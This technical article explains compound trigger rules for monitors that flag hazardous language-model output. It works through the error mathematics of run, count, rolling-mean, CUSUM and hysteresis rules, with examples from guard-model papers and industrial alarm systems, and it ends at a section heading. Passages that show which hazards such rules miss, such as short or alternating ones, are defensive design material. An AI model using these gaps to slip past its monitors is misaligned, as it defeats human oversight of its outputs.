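# Compound trigger rules for flagging hazardous AI outputs

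## What an alert rule on AI output consists of

An alert rule determines when a monitor on an AI system raises an alert. The monitor scores each piece of the system's output by how likely it is to be hazardous, for example because it explains how to make a weapon. The simplest rule has one condition, which is met when a score is at or above a set level called the intensity threshold. A compound trigger rule combines two or more conditions. The second is most often a duration condition, which requires scores to be high for a set number of steps, either in a row or within a window.

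Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and a monitor that scores the text at each token produces scores that jump around. Harmless words cause some of the jumps. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard model that scores replies while a language model writes them, and lists "crack" the pastry and "coke" the drink among the words that set it off by mistake. A rule that requires a second or third high score will ignore many of these spikes, but it will also raise real alerts later and miss any hazard that ends before the required number of steps has passed.

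### The parts of a monitor

A step is the unit at which a monitor gives a new score. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, deliberately define it loosely, so that it can be a token, one stage in a chain of reasoning, or a whole reply in a conversation. Some systems skip tokens to save computing. *PGuard* (2026), a guard for models that handle both images and text, has an option to report a score only once every few tokens, because risk tends to show across phrases and passages. The unit can also be larger. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes trained staff who review flagged accounts as well as flagged conversations, and who consider patterns of behaviour over time. An operator could also score an hour of traffic across its whole service. The choice matters because "three steps in a row" means a few words when the step is a token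 and a good part of a conversation when it is a whole reply.

The score can come from a separate classifier, a second model that reads the text. HaloGuard 2.0, for example, reads the user's request and the reply so far, and at each token of the reply it outputs a probability that the reply is unsafe. The score can also come from a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model writing the reply. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains that probes need much less computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe itself is the only extra work. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B, a small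 model, needs roughly 8 billion.

An alert rule cannot recover information that the score lacks. Schirmer and colleagues tested the same rules with two kinds of scores for step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. When the scores came from a dedicated checking model and about 30% of correct solutions were allowed to raise an alert, the rules caught more than 90% of the wrong ones. They caught about half when the scores came from the writing model's own confidence in its tokens.

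*ADTGuard* (2026) shows what good scores look like. On a harmless 424-token reply, the guard's score never rose above 0.0036. On a reply that phrased personal taunts in friendly language, the score rose as the suggestions accumulated and passed 0.5 at token 105. The guard withheld that token and everything after it, 132 of the reply's 236 tokens.

The operator decides what an alert does. The options Lenin and colleagues name are stopping the text, replacing the rest of it with a safe ending, and letting the reply finish but sending it for review. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a softer response, which sends some higher-risk requests to a less capable model and blocks others. According to Anthropic's help pages, users of Claude Fable 5 can turn off the automatic switch, in which case a block pauses the conversation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls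 AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a flagged process if its staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

An alert may also only call a better monitor. In a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more compute-intensive one or to a person. Cunningham and colleagues ran such a cascade on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a trial where the flags did not affect users. The first stage, a probe, passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. A false alarm at the first stage of such a system only uses some extra computing time, so its designers can set a much more sensitive rule there than they could if each alert cut a user off. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on a probe that reads users' prompts. A very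 low or very high probe score settles the case, and a language model classifies the cases in between.

### The errors and their names

A false alarm is an alert on a harmless case, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. This rate depends on whether a case is a token or a whole response. If a monitor wrongly flags one token in a thousand, a rule that needs only one high-scoring token would raise false alarms on a large share of long replies. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) counts whole responses. It fixes in advance the largest share of healthy responses that may raise an alarm, called the false-alarm budget, and sets the threshold to stay within it.

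A miss is a hazardous case that the monitor never flags. The miss rate is the share of hazardous cases that end this way.

Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of the hazard and the alert. Measuring it requires deciding where the hazard starts, which De Negri and colleagues call the onset, and people often disagree about the exact token. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, therefore relies on annotators who marked the first unsafe sentence. The alarm at token 105 in *ADTGuard* shows the same difficulty, since that token was formatting. Schirmer and colleagues avoid the onset by measuring the fraction of the output that the model had produced by the time of the alert, which is slightly different from measuring delay.

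A delayed alert matters because readers may already have received the harmful text. Lenin and colleagues point out that whenever their guard catches a harmful reply, the tokens between onset and alert have already been released. They advise operators who cannot accept this to hold back a short buffer of text before display. The buffer reduces exposure but makes every reader wait.

The base rate is the share of all cases that are hazardous, and on ordinary traffic it is usually tiny. In its safety report *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of that model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves 466 violations per million outputs. A monitor that caught all of them but also flagged 1% of the harmless outputs would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alert in twenty would be real. False alarms can also outnumber misses on test sets with far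 more harmful material. On a benchmark where 16.6% of replies were unsafe, the multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 made 1,482 false alarms and 360 misses, although it flagged only 6.1% of the safe replies and missed 7.5% of the unsafe ones.

Alarm fatigue is the tendency of people to respond to alerts more slowly, or not at all, after many that needed no action. False alarms can therefore also lead to missed hazards, because a tired reviewer may overlook a correct alert.

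### The forms of rule

The baseline rule triggers an alert on a single high score. Schirmer and colleagues use this rule with the same threshold at every step, and they list as one of its limitations that it ignores how the scores change over time. The other forms all take that change into account in some way.

A run rule requires several high scores in a row. Engineers call the two-in-a-row version debouncing. Qwen3Guard's streaming version flags a reply at a token only if the guard classes both that token and the one before it as unsafe or controversial. Multilingual HaloGuard requires three tokens in a row to score 0.675 or more. A rule that needs m high scores in a row raises the alert m − 1 tokens after the first of them. This delay is trivial in a long reply, but the rule can never fire on a reply shorter than m tokens.

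One low score resets a run to zero, so a hazard with an occasional harmless word in it can go unflagged. A count rule tolerates such gaps because it requires only k high scores among the last n steps, or k since the start. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built a monitor that stops a reply once k of its tokens have counted as harmful, wherever they fall. A larger k produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Li and colleagues suggest a small k for filtering what children read and a larger one for customer service, where needless interruptions annoy people. When the count runs from the start, a long harmless reply has more chances to reach k than a short one. Counting only the last n steps partly removes this dependence on length, but n must then be chosen too.

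A rolling-mean rule compares the average score over the last few steps with a threshold, so a moderately high stretch and a short, very high one can both reach it. Kramár and colleagues test a probe whose final score is the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens. Cunningham and colleagues average over 16 tokens when they train their probe, so that one outlier token does not cause a whole exchange to be flagged. In use, they switch to an exponential moving average, which mixes each new score with the previous average and so requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

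A running total has no fixed window. CUSUM (cumulative sum) adds each score's difference from a reference level, so scores below that level lower the total, though never below zero. The detector in *TRACE* (2026) uses a total that never falls. It treats each token as carrying a small independent chance of harm and computes the chance that harm has occurred at least once, so a 1% chance at each of 100 tokens gives a total of about 63%. Running totals can pick up evidence too weak to show at any single step, but they take time to build.

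An alert rule can combine a condition for a single very high score with one for a run of moderately high scores. The English version of HaloGuard 2.0 raises an alert at the first token that scores 0.975 or more, or at the second of two consecutive tokens that both score 0.70 or more. Lenin and colleagues added the first condition to catch short harmful replies. A rule that requires a long run of high scores, or a high average over a window, cannot fire on an answer of one to three tokens. This weakness is easy to miss in ordinary test results because most test sets contain few answers that short.

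The last form, hysteresis, sets the threshold for ending an alert lower than the threshold for starting it, so a score that hovers around one level does not switch the alert on and off. Chemical plants use it. In the simulated plant of *OperAItor* (2026), an alarm with limit L and margin h starts when the reading reaches L and clears only when the reading falls below L − h. The *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) applies hysteresis to AI agents. Low scores are bad in this framework, so the alert starts below 70 and ends only at 73 or above. A monitor that cuts off a reply does not need hysteresis. HaloGuard's verdict, for example, stays "unsafe" permanently once the rule has fired.

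### Seven scores under different rules

Suppose a monitor scores seven steps 0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.2. The scores spike at step 2 and stay moderately high from step 4 to step 6.

| Rule | Setting | First alert |
|---|---|---|
| One high score | at least 0.8 | step 2 |
| Run | two in a row of at least 0.6 | step 5 |
| Count in a window | three of the last four at least 0.6 | step 5 |
| Count since the start | three in total of at least 0.6 | step 5 |
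| Rolling mean | three-step mean of at least 0.62 | step 6 |
| Running total (CUSUM) | excess over 0.5 adds up to at least 0.6 | step 6 |
| Severe once or moderate for two | 0.975 once, or 0.70 twice in a row | never |

The single-score rule is the right one when the danger lies in the spike, such as one line that gives away a home address. No other rule in the table would have fired if the text had ended at step 3. If the danger instead lies in the stretch, such as a procedure that unfolds over several sentences, the single-score rule fires at step 2 only because the spike happens to be there. The stretch itself peaks at 0.7, which is too low to trigger it. The run rule suits this hazard best because the spike does not affect that rule.

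The counts and the rolling mean fall somewhere between. Both counts reach three at step 5 only because the spike is one of the three. The rolling mean is 0.60 at step 4, when its window still includes the 0.9 spike. A threshold of 0.60 instead of 0.62 would therefore trigger the alert two steps earlier, and the spike would account for half of the sum used to calculate that mean.

The combined rule never fires because the table uses HaloGuard's thresholds. The spike stays below 0.975, and the value of 0.7 at step 5 has no neighbouring value of at least 0.70. Lowering the threshold in the second condition to 0.6 would produce an alert at step 5. Thresholds set for one monitor are unsafe to copy to another.

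Hysteresis changes the number of alerts here. If an alert starts at 0.6 and ends as soon as the score drops below 0.6, a reviewer gets two alerts, one at step 2 and one at step 4. If it ends only when the score drops below 0.25, the reviewer gets a single alert that lasts from step 2 until step 7.

### When a duration condition pays

A duration condition is worth adding only if the false alarms it removes would do more harm than the misses and delay it adds. This depends heavily on the base rate. With OpenAI's harassment figure as the base rate, a duration condition that lowers the false alarm rate by a tenth of a percentage point per output but raises the miss rate by ten percentage points would remove about 1,000 false alarms and add about 47 misses in a million outputs. Leaving delay aside, the condition is worthwhile if one miss does less harm than about 21 false alarms, which may well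 be true for rude remarks but almost certainly isn't for instructions on making a nerve agent.

An alert's value also depends on the response to it. *RESCUE* (2026) reports tests of failure monitors on AI models that control robots. When the robots were already competent, no monitor did demonstrably better than never intervening. One monitor did in three of six evaluations where the experimenters had weakened the robots to make failures more common. Changing the intervention that the same alarm triggered could also improve the outcome.

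## The mathematics of requiring a high score to last

How much a duration condition reduces false alarms depends mostly on how often harmless text scores high and whether those high scores come singly or in groups.

In the simplest model, each token of a harmless response has the same probability p of scoring at or above the intensity threshold, regardless of how the other tokens score. Token scores in real text are not independent, which has large consequences, but the corrections are easier to follow after the basic formulas.

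### False alarms in long responses

If each token in a harmless response has an independent probability p of scoring high, a rule that needs only one high token flags a response of L tokens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ. With p = 0.01 and 1,000 tokens, this probability is over 99.9%, so a monitor that scores 99% of harmless tokens correctly still flags almost every response of that length. Flagging only 1% of them would require a p of about one in 100,000.

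Now suppose the rule requires n high tokens in a row. Let Eₙ be the average number of tokens up to the end of the first such run. Before a run of n there must be a run of n − 1, which takes Eₙ₋₁ tokens on average, and then one more token arrives. With probability p it is high and completes the run. Otherwise the count returns to zero and the wait starts again. This gives

Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − p)Eₙ,

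which rearranges to Eₙ = (Eₙ₋₁ + 1) / p. Since E₀ is zero, E₁ is 1/p, E₂ is 1/p + 1/p², and in general

Eₙ = 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pⁿ = (1 − pⁿ) / (pⁿ(1 − p)).

With p = 0.01, the average wait for a false alarm is 100 tokens for a single high score, 10,100 for two in a row and 1,010,100 for three. Each additional token required multiplies the wait by about 1/p. The next table converts these waits into the share of harmless responses that each rule flags.

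| Length of response | One high token | Two in a row | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 tokens | over 99.9% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 tokens | over 99.9% | 63% | 1% |

As long as false-alarm rates are small, a response ten times as long is about ten times as likely to cause a false alarm. An operator who tests a rule on short chat replies will therefore underestimate how often it flags long documents. If a monitor reads a whole conversation as one stream, the relevant length is that of the conversation.

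### Hazards that end too soon

Hazardous tokens do not all score high either. Suppose each does so with probability 0.8, again independently, and the hazardous passage is three tokens long. A single-score rule misses the passage only if all three tokens score low, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2³). A rule that needs two high scores in a row misses it 23% of the time. A rule that needs three in a row misses it 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), because every token must score high.

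Requiring a high score to last mainly increases misses on short hazards. For the three-in-a-row rule, the miss rate drops from 49% to about 4% when the passage is ten tokens long, and to about 0.1% at twenty tokens. The rule can therefore miss half of leaked passwords but almost no long sets of instructions.

The alert is still delayed for long hazards, and the waiting-time formula gives the average delay when p is set to 0.8, the probability that a hazardous token scores high. On average, the alert comes after 1.25 hazardous tokens if the rule requires one high score, 2.8 if it requires two in a row and 4.8 if it requires three. If hazardous tokens score high only half the time, three in a row take 14 tokens on average, and at a probability of 0.3 they take 51. A duration condition therefore works poorly with a threshold that hazardous text only sometimes reaches.

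### Counting high scores in a window

An m-of-n rule is a count rule that requires at least m high scores among the last n. At any given step, the probability that harmless text meets this condition is

the sum, for k from m to n, of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of n. This is the binomial formula, and when m equals n it reduces to pⁿ, the chance that the last n tokens all score high.

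With p = 0.01, the formula gives about 0.00001 for a rule that requires high scores on three of the last five tokens, ten times the figure for three in a row. The three-of-five rule misses 6% of five-token hazards whose tokens each score high with probability 0.8, compared with 28% for the three-in-a-row rule.

The binomial formula gives the chance of a false alarm at one step. Multiplying that chance by the number of steps overstates the chance of a false alarm on a whole response, because neighbouring windows share four of their five tokens and the same three high scores can satisfy the rule at several consecutive steps. For a harmless response of 1,000 tokens, multiplication gives about 1%, but the true figure is about 0.6%.

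Adnan (2013), in *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, compared both kinds of rule on a flow measurement from an oil-sands plant. In this comparison, the false alarm rate is the share of fault-free time during which the alarm is on, and the miss rate is the share of faulty time during which it is off. With the same threshold for every rule, the three-of-five rule had a false alarm rate of 4.65%, a miss rate of 15.6% and a delay of four samples. Requiring five of five lowered the false alarm rate to 1.23% but raised the miss rate to 24.08% and the delay to six samples.

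When Adnan varied the threshold, five in a row was more accurate than the count rule if false alarms and misses counted equally, so the rules differ in more than the balance they strike, which is all those figures alone would suggest. The count rule was faster, and in simulations small threshold changes affected its error rates less. The plant's faults lasted far longer than five samples, so the comparison favours strict runs more than a test on hazards a few tokens long would.

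### When high scores come in groups

Suppose harmless tokens still score high 1% of the time, but half the time a high-scoring token is followed by another. The probability that three given tokens in a row all score high is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, which is 2,500 times the probability of 0.000001 under independence.

The effect on whole responses is just as large. The average wait for three high scores in a row falls from about a million tokens to about 800, and the share of harmless 1,000-token responses that the rule flags rises from 0.1% to about 71%. For two in a row, the share rises from 9% to about 92%. For a single high score, it falls very slightly, to about 99%, because the same number of high tokens now falls into fewer separate groups.

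More generally, if a high-scoring token follows another with probability r, the chance that n particular tokens in a row all score high is p × rⁿ⁻¹. Each added token multiplies the chance by r, which is a half here, compared with a hundredth if the tokens were independent. To reach the 0.1% that the independent model gives for three in a row, an operator would have to require about thirteen in a row.

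The scores of language monitors are likely to show such grouping for three reasons. A guard model that scores each token in context reads almost the same text from one token to the next, so whatever misled it at one token is usually still there at the next. A tokenizer often splits one alarming word into several tokens. Topics also persist, so a harmless chemistry lesson can keep using the vocabulary of a dangerous one for pages.

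Smoothing also makes high scores cluster. Adnan points out that moving averages of independent readings are not themselves independent, because neighbouring averages share most of their inputs. Two successive 16-token averages have 15 scores in common, which gives them a correlation of about 0.94 even if the raw scores are uncorrelated. An average above the threshold will probably still be above it at the next token, so requiring two or three high averages in a row filters out little beyond what the averaging already removes.

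False alarms can be strongly grouped in time. *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) describes a monitor that listens for sounds of distress. One volunteer's phone produced 55 false alarms in 39 hours. A 30-minute timeout after each alarm reduced these to three, whereas it would have left about half of them if they had come at random moments. Another volunteer's 1,197 false alarms in 13.5 hours fell to 14. Audio differs from text, so these numbers do not carry over to a language monitor, but they show how wrong a calculation that assumes independence can be.

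Grouping also changes the miss rates. If 80% of tokens in the three-token hazard still score high, but a high token is followed by another 90% of the time, the three-in-a-row rule misses 35% of such passages instead of 49%, because high scores cluster. The single-score rule misses 7% instead of 0.8%, because low scores cluster too. Switching to a run rule therefore loses fewer short hazards than the independent model predicts, but also removes far fewer false alarms.

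The formulas therefore help explain how a rule behaves, but they are not a safe way to predict its error rates. To measure the false-alarm rate, an operator has to run the complete rule over harmless responses of realistic length and count how many it flags. Even if it flags none, the operator needs about 3,000 responses to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% per response.

Waiting can still help when scores are unstable and dependent. In *Fire Now, Fire Later*, Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues (2019) studied alarms on business processes, such as the payment of unemployment benefits in the Netherlands. After each event in a case, a model predicts how likely the case is to end badly. Their "delayed firing" raises an alarm only after a set number of consecutive high predictions. On records of real cases, this delay lowered the net cost compared with firing at the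 first high prediction. Their cost model covers bad outcomes, interventions and harm from unnecessary interventions, and it allows for late interventions being less effective. Later experiments on language models test the same idea at the token level.

### Joining conditions with "and" or "or"

A run rule joins its steps with "and", so every score in the run must be high. Designers can also join whole conditions with "and" or "or". With "and", the combined rule's false alarm rate cannot exceed that of the stricter condition, but the rule misses any hazard that doesn't meet both conditions. With "or", the rule misses only hazards that meet neither condition, but its false alarm rate can be as high as the sum of the two conditions' rates.

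A compound rule can raise an alert on one extreme score or on three moderate ones in a row. Suppose one in 100 harmless tokens reaches the moderate threshold, one in 100,000 reaches the extreme threshold, and scores are independent. The table shows the share of cases that each version flags.

| Case | One extreme score | Three moderate in a row | Either ("or") | Both ("and") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
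| Harmless response of 1,000 tokens | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.1% | about 0.001% |
| One-token hazard, extreme with probability 0.9 | 90% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 20-token hazard, each token moderate with probability 0.8, never extreme | 0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 20-token hazard, each token at least moderate with probability 0.8 and extreme with probability 0.05 | 64% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 64% |
| Hazard that alternates between moderate and low scores | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

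The "or" version catches both hazards confined to one token and those that score moderately over many tokens, which no single branch does. It adds few false alarms here because the extreme threshold is so strict. Even so, the extreme branch causes ten of every eleven false alarms, although harmless tokens reach its threshold a thousand times less often than the moderate one. If harmless tokens reached the extreme threshold once in 10,000 tokens, the combined rule would flag almost 10% of harmless responses.

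When high scores cluster, the run branch becomes the main source of false alarms. If half of the high-scoring tokens in harmless responses are followed by another, that branch alone flags about 71% of harmless responses, and tightening the extreme threshold would hardly reduce the false alarms. A designer therefore needs to know which branch is causing them before adjusting either.

None of the four versions flags the alternating hazard in the last row. A third branch that required three moderate scores among the last five would flag it, but would also cause more false alarms.

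Manufacturers have long used rules of the "or" kind on control charts, which plot measurements from a production line. In a basic Shewhart chart, a measurement more than three standard deviations from the mean signals a problem. The Western Electric company published additional tests in 1956, and Adnan lists them along with the basic one. A process needs attention if any of these occurs:

- one measurement lies more than three standard deviations from the mean;
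- two of three successive measurements lie more than two standard deviations out, on the same side;
- four of five lie more than one standard deviation out, on the same side;
- eight in a row lie on the same side of the mean.

The additional tests detect small, lasting shifts that the three-deviation limit would miss for a long time, but they also produce more false alarms. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, a healthy process exceeds the three-deviation limit 0.27% of the time, or once in about 370 measurements. A healthy measurement falls above the mean with probability 0.5, so by the waiting-time formula, it takes 510 measurements on average to get eight in a row above it. Runs below the mean are equally common, so the average wait for a run on either side is 255. Raising an alarm when either of these two tests is met shortens the average time to a false alarm from about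 370 measurements to about 150, and the remaining two tests shorten it further.

*Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules* (Champ and Woodall, 1987) shows how to calculate such waiting times exactly. Adding the rates gives only an approximation, because one series of measurements can satisfy several rules. The exact method treats the chart as a Markov chain, a system that moves between a fixed set of states with known probabilities. Each state records the history needed to apply the rules, such as how many recent measurements were high. *Signal Probabilities of Runs Rules Supplementing a Shewhart Control Chart* (Champ and Woodall, 1997) extends the method to calculate how likely each rule, or group of rules, is to cause the signal.

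Replacing a single-score rule with a run rule at the same threshold can only reduce false alarms, whereas keeping the single-score rule and adding a run rule with "or" can only increase them.

### Delay timers and deadbands in industrial plants

Brief spikes also cause trouble in the control rooms of power stations and chemical plants. Engineers call an alarm that rapidly switches on and off a chattering alarm. *An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) cites one estimate that chattering makes up 10% to 60% of alarms, and an analysis of 75 alarm systems that put the average above 70%. At a power station in Shandong, China, one alarm compared the readings of 54 temperature sensors and sounded when they differed by more than 8 degrees. It went off 105 times in one hour, never for longer than two one-second samples.

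The standard remedy is a delay timer. Its on-delay is a run rule, which starts the alarm only after enough consecutive high samples, and its off-delay stops the alarm only after enough consecutive low ones. An on-delay of three samples would have suppressed all 105 of those alarms.

Wang and Chen (2014), in *Online reduction of chattering alarms due to random noise and oscillation*, examined a 24-hour record of the same kind of alarm, with 1,117 activations. They propose a default timer of 20 samples, based on a rule of thumb that an alarm repeating more than three times a minute is chattering. They note that a six-sample timer would also have removed all the activations, with less delay, because each was shorter than six seconds. They treat every activation as a nuisance, so the example measures the timer's benefit but not its miss rate.

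Wang and Chen calculate the average delay with the waiting-time formula derived above, replacing p with the probability that a faulty sample scores high. They observe that the delay stays close to the timer's length if faulty samples rarely drop below the threshold, and grows very quickly if they often do. With a 20-sample timer, the average delay is 22 samples when 1% of faulty samples drop below the threshold, and 429 when 20% do. An operator who assumed a delay of about 20 samples would be badly wrong in the second case.

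Alarm engineers therefore look at false alarms, misses and delay together. *Performance Assessment and Design for Univariate Alarm Systems* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2012) bases a design method on these three measures and the tradeoffs among them. For faulty sensors, *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) instead fixes the miss rate and compares methods by delay and false alarm rate.

Adnan gives a worked design for the oil-sands flow measurement, which the plant sampled once a second. The requirements were a false alarm rate and a miss rate of at most 2% each, and an average delay of at most eight seconds. Adnan set the on-delay and off-delay to the same length. For each length, Adnan found the threshold at which the two error rates were equal, then read off the average delay.

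| Samples in a row | Threshold | False alarm rate and miss rate | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.97 | 3.19% | 1.28 seconds |
| 3 | 33.97 | 0.64% | 2.75 seconds |
| 4 | 33.97 | 0.11% | 4.44 seconds |
| 5 | 33.97 | 0.02% | 6.37 seconds |

Timers of three, four or five samples all meet the requirements. The rates imply that a single reading falls on the wrong side of the threshold about 12% of the time, so the timer turns a poor detector into a very good one while adding a delay of a few seconds. The threshold mattered just as much. With the conventional limit of three standard deviations above the mean, 35.84, a four-sample timer produced almost no false alarms but missed more than 90% of the faulty time. That limit suits a rule that acts on single readings, but a rule that also requires a duration needs a lower threshold, so operators need to choose the two settings together.

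The rates in the table come from formulas for independent readings. In *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, Adnan, Izadi and Chen (2011) explicitly assume that readings are independent and that engineers know how they are distributed both with and without a fault. If the noise in the flow measurement came in clusters, the five-sample timer's real false alarm rate would be higher than 0.02%.

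Wang and Chen studied a signal for which the assumption clearly fails. The water level in a heater at the Shandong plant swung regularly across its alarm limit and caused 244 alarms in 24 hours, many of them more than 20 seconds apart. For such signals they set the timer from measured durations. The number of samples required is T + S / √(2f), where T is the average duration of past nuisance alarms, S is their standard deviation and f is the acceptable false alarm rate. If the alarms lasted 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and the acceptable rate was 2%, the timer would be 20 seconds. The formula relies on a bound that holds if the durations are symmetric around their average, and the result is capped at the maximum acceptable delay. Because the heater's level was above the limit most of the time, they measured the gaps between its alarms instead of the alarms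 themselves.

The other common remedy is a deadband, the industrial name for hysteresis. The alarm starts when a reading exceeds an upper limit and ends when a reading falls below a lower limit. In Adnan and colleagues' model, if a reading has probability a of exceeding the upper limit and probability b of falling below the lower one, the alarm is on for a / (a + b) of the time.

A deadband's benefit depends on where the readings lie. If they hover near the upper limit and exceed it 30% of the time, then without a deadband b, the chance that an active alarm clears at the next reading, is 0.7, and the alarm starts 21 times per 100 readings. A wide deadband that reduces b to 0.1 cuts this to 7.5 times, but the alarm is then on 75% of the time instead of 30%. If readings exceed the limit only 1% of the time, in isolated spikes, a deadband that halves b leaves the number of alarms almost unchanged,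 at just under one per 100 readings. The first spike still sets off the alarm, and only a duration condition or a higher threshold can prevent that.

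## The mathematics of adding up weak evidence

Run rules and count rules treat a score just under the intensity threshold the same as a score of zero. With a threshold of 0.6, a run rule therefore misses a hazard whose scores alternate between 0.7 and 0.4, though a count rule can catch it. Neither can catch a passage that scores 0.55 for fifty steps in a row, even if harmless text averages 0.2 and almost never produces such a run.

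CUSUM can catch both passages because it uses the size of each score and carries the result forward. At each step it computes

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k),

where xₜ is the score at step t, k is the reference level and the total starts at zero. The alert comes when Sₜ reaches a limit h. With k = 0.5 and h = 0.6, the alternating scores add 0.2 and then take away 0.1, so the total reaches 0.6 at the ninth step. The constant 0.55 adds 0.05 each time and gets there at the twelfth.

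The same settings give these totals for the seven scores used earlier:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.2 |
| Score minus 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | −0.3 |
| Total | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The alert comes at step 6. No single score can cause it, because a score of 1 adds only 0.5 to the total. But the spike at step 2 contributes to it. If step 2 had scored 0.2, the total would have peaked at 0.45 and the rule would not have fired.

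The floor at zero keeps earlier harmless text from delaying the detection of a new hazard. Without it, 1,000 tokens that average 0.2 would bring the total to −300, and hazardous text that scored 0.7 per token would take 1,500 tokens to bring the total back to zero.

### How much each step should count

Ideally, the amount added at each step is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the score in hazardous text divided by its probability in harmless text. A low score subtracts less when hazardous text often scores low. Suppose 1% of harmless tokens and 30% of hazardous ones score high. A high score then adds ln 30, or 3.4, and a low score subtracts 0.35, so it takes about ten low scores to cancel one high one. If 80% of hazardous tokens score high instead, a high score adds 4.4 and a low one subtracts 1.6, so three low scores are enough.

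If harmless and hazardous scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, the likelihood ratio gives the simple recursion again, with k halfway between the two means. The next table uses such a case, with independent scores that have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in harmless text and 1 in hazardous text. Each rule's settings produce one false alarm per 930 harmless tokens on average. The last column shows what happens if the hazard is much more obvious than the designer expected.

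| Rule | Average tokens to alert, hazard mean 1 | Average tokens to alert, hazard mean 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One score of at least 3.07 | 52 | 1.2 |
| Three in a row of at least 1.25 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Five in a row of at least 0.61 | 21 | 5.0 |
| CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 | 10 | 2.0 |

CUSUM detects the weak hazard twice as fast as the best run rule, and the run rule gets slower again if it requires more than six scores in a row. The single-score rule is the fastest on the obvious hazard, which is a reason to join it to CUSUM with "or".

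### What statisticians have proved about CUSUM

The statistician E. S. Page introduced CUSUM in 1954 for quality control. He judged it by the average time to a false alarm and the average time to an alert when the change is present from the start. But the delay before an alert also depends on when the change happens, and no rule can minimise that delay for every possible onset at once, as Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025) explain in *Change, dependence, and discovery*.

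Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, therefore compared rules by their worst case, taking both the least favourable onset and the least favourable scores before it. For CUSUM, this means that the total is at zero when the hazard begins. Among rules whose average time to a false alarm is at least γ, the smallest possible worst-case delay approaches

ln γ / I

as γ grows, and CUSUM achieves it. Here I is the average log-likelihood ratio of a hazardous step, or how much evidence each such step supplies. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay for every γ, not only in the limit.

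Because the formula is logarithmic, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 2.3 / I steps of delay. For the weak hazard in the table, where I is 0.5, that is 4.6 tokens. The formula is only approximate when γ is modest. It gives 13.7 tokens for the table's CUSUM, whereas the actual average is 10.4.

### Where text breaks the assumptions

Both proofs assume that the designer knows how scores are distributed before and after the change. An operator can learn the distribution before the change from plenty of harmless text, but Tartakovsky and colleagues note that the distribution afterward is rarely known. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, address this by averaging several detectors, each suited to a different size of change. Their method also works when the distribution is unknown, if the scores have a known range, as a monitor's probabilities do. They demonstrate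 it on the point differences of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, where it detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned.

The proofs also assume independent observations. The statistician Tze Leung Lai showed in 1998 that CUSUM remains optimal in the limit for dependent data, provided that each likelihood ratio takes all earlier observations into account and that evidence builds up at a steady average rate. With dependent data, the one-line recursion generally no longer works, so the monitor has to compare the possible starting points separately, and Lai limited the comparison to recent ones. Neither result covers a monitor that feeds raw token scores into the one-line recursion.

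A less obvious assumption of the theorem is that once scores become hazardous, they stay hazardous until the alert, so CUSUM always detects the hazard eventually and only the delay matters. But a hazard in a reply can end after ten tokens, and the theorem gives no miss rate for a hazard that brief.

The recursion fits better when each step is a whole interaction and the operator monitors the service over weeks. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, proposes such alarms for shifts in refusals or hallucination rates. A shift that follows a model update would last until someone fixed it. The interactions still aren't independent, because users adapt their prompts to earlier replies. The recursion can also run over the turns of a single conversation, but a shift may not last there, or the turns may not be independent.

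### E-processes and a limit on false alarms

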